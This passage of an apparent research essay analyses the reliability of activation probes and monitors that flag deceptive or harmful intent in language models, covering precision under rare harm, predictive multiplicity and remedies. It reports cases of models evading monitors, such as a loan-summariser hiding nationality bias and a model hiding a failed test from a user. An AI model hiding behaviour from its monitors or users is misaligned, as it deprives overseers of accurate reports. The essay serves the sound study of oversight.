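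A ρ² of 0.9 is high, corresponding for a simple test to a reliability of 0.9. The psychologist Jum Nunnally regarded that as the minimum for decisions about individuals, according to *The development of a new measure of quality of life*. He accepted 0.8 for comparing groups. But when ρ² is 0.9, γ is 0.80, so the two most different sets of scores that fit the data would share only 38% of their top 1%. Peeters lists uncertainty and non-uniqueness as separate forms of indeterminacy. The interval describes the uncertainty about one case, and the overlap shows how much non-uniqueness can change a list of flags.

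A probe's developer can't calculate such an interval from test results, because the results don't determine the correlation between the probe's readings and the intention. In the earlier example with imperfect labels, that correlation could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. For a reading two standard deviations above average, the interval for the intention would run from −0.82 to 2.66 if the correlation were 0.46, and from 1.59 to 2.34 if it were 0.98. The labels don't determine which interval is right, so reporting only the narrow one would give false confidence.

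### False alarms when every probe agrees

Most flags can be wrong even if every rival probe would flag the same conversations. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% catches 79.7% of them, the detection rate Llorente-Saguer found. It would flag about 80 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7.4% of its flags would be correct.

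This share is the monitor's precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, gives the general formula:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where π is the share of cases that are harmful, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. If half the conversations were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.8%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how misleading a test set can be. Of its 165 agent runs, 144 were failures, and precision was 97% to 99%. One detector caught 63.2% of failures at a false-positive rate of 10%. If 5% of runs failed, its precision would be 25%, and if 1% failed, 6%.

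Adding equivalent probes doesn't correct this kind of error unless they make different mistakes, so their agreement isn't always strong evidence. Suppose the developer adds a second probe with the same error rates and investigates only conversations that both probes flag. If their errors are unrelated, both flag about 64 harmful conversations and 10 harmless ones, so 86% of the shared flags are right. If their readings on harmless conversations correlate at 0.80, both flag about 380 harmless ones, and only 14% to 17% of the shared flags are right. If the two probes always agree, the figure stays at 7.4%.

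Even a single probe can produce a different verdict when the same case is run again. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three language models to classify film reviews or spam, then varied the numerical precision and the number of texts processed together, which both affect how the hardware rounds numbers. With the prompt alone, 0.076% of verdicts changed. By the twentieth generated token, 2.76% changed, although accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points.

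Rounding changed verdicts mostly by tipping near-ties between two possible next tokens, which led the model to write a different text. At the twentieth token, verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and 0.15% of cases where it had not. A reviewer can avoid most of these changes by storing the flagged text and recomputing the reading from it. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding than the probes tested, because safety probes use strict thresholds on harder cases.

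### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced a way to measure predictive multiplicity. They start with a baseline classifier and collect every classifier of the same type whose error rate is at most a small amount ε higher. Two measures then describe the set:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one of these classifiers decides differently from the baseline.
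- Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single one of them.

The simplest example in "Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" has 100 cases in four groups of 25, and no linear classifier can get more than three groups right. Four classifiers tie for best, each failing on a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy (the largest share of predictions that can change when one classifier replaces another) is 50%. The ambiguity (the share of cases whose prediction depends on which classifier the developer picks) is 100%. On real data for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, a classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed the prediction for over 17% of people, and ambiguity was 44%.

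Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, because two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only when one of them is wrong. When harm is rare, this bound isn't reassuring even for an accurate monitor. The monitor with 1,079 flags is wrong about 1.02% of conversations, so a rival with the same error rates can disagree with it on at most 2.04%. At that limit, the two monitors would share only about 60 flags. A developer would learn much more from discrepancy as a share of flagged cases than as a share of all cases.

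Kramár and colleagues' probes for cyberattack requests probably come closest to a practical example. Two of their designs had almost the same overall test error, 2.50% and 2.53%. The first missed 3.58% of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) and the second missed 11.28%, so they disagreed on at least 7.7% of those prompts. But the first also wrongly flagged 12.75% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 5.37% for the second. Some of the difference may come from where each design's threshold was set, but a developer choosing by overall error would have had almost no reason to prefer either one.

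Kramár and colleagues also trained each of their probes from 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had kept. A developer who trains probes from many seeds already has alternatives to compare and could record how many of the good ones flag each case.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for decisions about people, called an individual conflict ratio. They argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to report accuracy for individuals as well as overall. They think the organisation using the system should know when comparably accurate models give conflicting results for someone. Their method needs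 only repeated training with different starting points, settings or data, so it could work for probes too.

Retraining finds only some of the possible rivals. To measure ambiguity exactly, Marx and colleagues look for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the decision on one case. A developer could do this for a single flagged conversation and see how much the reversal lowers accuracy. With thousands of activations and a few hundred training examples, however, it usually doesn't lower accuracy on the training data at all, because the examples leave so many weights free. Almost every new conversation would then count as ambiguous. The search is informative only if the developer also limits the size of the weights or requires the rival to do well on a large separate test set.

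A trivial difference in score can also move a reading near the threshold to the other side. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts a case as ambiguous only if a competing model changes the case's estimated risk by at least a chosen amount. Ambiguity is the share of cases that meet this test, and a monitor that gave no verdict on them would leave that share undecided.

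### How much determinacy each use needs

Tracking how often harm occurs needs very little agreement about individual cases. A company can estimate the harmful share of its traffic as

(share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the monitor with 1,079 flags, this gives (1.0787% − 1%) / (79.7% − 1%), or 0.1%, the correct rate. A rival probe with the same error rates would give the same estimate on average, even if it flagged different conversations. Khatri's changed verdicts also mostly cancel in a count, since at the twentieth token 6,671 changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other.

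The estimate depends on stable error rates. If the false-positive rate rose unnoticed from 1% to 1.1%, the company would estimate 227 harmful conversations per 100,000 instead of 100. And if the probe responded to role-play as well as deception, an increase in interactive fiction would look like a rise in deception.

A probe's score only has to beat chance to help choose conversations for human review. Reviewing the monitor's 1,079 flagged conversations finds about 80 harmful ones, compared with about one among 1,079 chosen at random. When equally good probes disagree, the choice of probe still affects which harmful conversations go unread and whose harmless conversations a stranger reads. Reviewers can correct most false alarms, but this is harder when the flag is for deception that would leave no trace in the text.

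Disagreement between models can help decide which cases to review. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, send a case to an expert if the combined prediction of several models is close to the threshold or changes when the input is slightly perturbed. In tests on fine-tuned language models, this left far fewer wrong predictions unreviewed than auditing a single model did, and required moderately more reviews. But cases that every model gets wrong can look perfectly consistent. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* classes these as undetectable errors, because comparing the models doesn't reveal them.

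Automatically blocking an output requires a more reliable individual score because nobody checks the case first. At 7.4% precision, the monitor would block more than 12 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Kramár and colleagues therefore weight the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate when they set a threshold. If half of the equivalent probes would let a case through, it is a poor candidate for automatic blocking, but it may be worth sending to a second classifier. However, blocking a harmful output doesn't require establishing intent.

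The most demanding use of a reading is to conclude that a model intended to deceive someone. This requires a low rate of false alarms, agreement among equivalent probes, and evidence that the reading tracks the intention rather than something that accompanied it in training. The model must also have had a definite intention. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded bias towards certain nationalities and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, so the monitor missed the bias. It might have planned to hide the bias, or it might only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag this model, so a high reading could not establish what it intended.

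### What each remedy can fix

Developers can reduce some of these ambiguities, but each remedy works on a different one.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report the range across equivalent probes | Reveals cases that depend on the choice of probe | Mistakes and aliases the probes share |
| Test cases where candidate concepts disagree | Rules out particular aliases | Aliases nobody has tested |
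| Causal interventions | Show whether changing a direction changes behaviour | Other directions with the same effect |
| Independent evidence about the case | Separates true flags from false alarms | Intentions that leave no other evidence |

To report a range, a developer could train several probes with different seeds, layers and samples of the training data, and keep those that perform about equally well on a separate test set. Their raw readings may be on different scales, so it is better to give the case's percentile among ordinary conversations. The developer might then report that 14 of 20 probes flagged the conversation and that its percentile ranged from 96.2 to 99.9. This is more informative than a single reading of 0.97, although the range covers only the probes that the developer trained.

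The range also excludes errors that all the probes share. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* distinguishes a measurement's uncertainty from systematic error, and aliasing behaves like systematic error. *Telling FIBS* describes an ensemble of six linear probes, each fitted independently to a different layer with the same labels. If the labels fit two concepts equally well, all six probes could follow the wrong one and agree closely. Their agreement would show only that many layers carry the concept the probes learned. In the game with allies and rivals, probes for three separately trained copies of Gemma all ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards.

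Adding a different kind of signal can help more than adding similar models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares ways to detect unfamiliar kinds of misaligned behaviour. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a single guard model caught 38.8% of this behaviour, and an ensemble of guards caught 37.0%. One guard combined with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, caught 43.1%. The perplexity score isn't learned from the guard's labels, so it is less likely to repeat the guard's mistakes.

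The most direct way to test for aliasing is to use cases where the candidate concepts disagree. If a flagged conversation contains role-play, the developer can check how the probe scores honest role-play and deception without role-play. Adding labelled rival trials to the ally game ruled out a probe for the prescribed answer, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that these trials still don't single out one direction in the activations. Such tests may also show that the flagged case belongs to a difficult group. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) examines monitors that predict whether a hint changed a language model's answer. For some questions, the correct label depends on the wording, because the model answers two phrasings differently even without the hint. All the monitors did worse on these questions.

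An intervention on the model can also rule out an alias. A probe for harmful requests might really be detecting that the model is about to refuse. But when Llorente-Saguer moved probes from the instruction-tuned models to the abliterated ones, which no longer refuse, the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.003, so they can't have depended much on a coming refusal. In earlier work that Llorente-Saguer cites, removing a direction inside the model stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal in general, but it doesn't show that a high reading in one conversation caused the model's behavior there. Other directions could also have much the same effect.

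Independent evidence can change the conclusion about a single case the most. Before the probe flags a conversation, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 999. The flag multiplies those odds by 79.7, the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which raises the probability of harm to 7.4%. Suppose an investigator then checks the system's logs, and the check comes back positive for 80% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, a positive result multiplies the odds by another 16 and raises the probability to 56%. A flag from a second probe that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would leave the probability at 7.4%.

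When a model is suspected of deception, the best additional evidence may come from changing the situation. Smith and colleagues recommend placing the model in closely related scenarios that manipulate its beliefs, then measuring how its actions change. If a model hides a failed test from a user, an investigator could rerun the conversation with a user who has already seen the test results. A model trying to create a false belief would have less reason to hide the failure, while one repeating a trained habit might hide it anyway. The investigator can use the probe's reading to choose which conversation to rerun.
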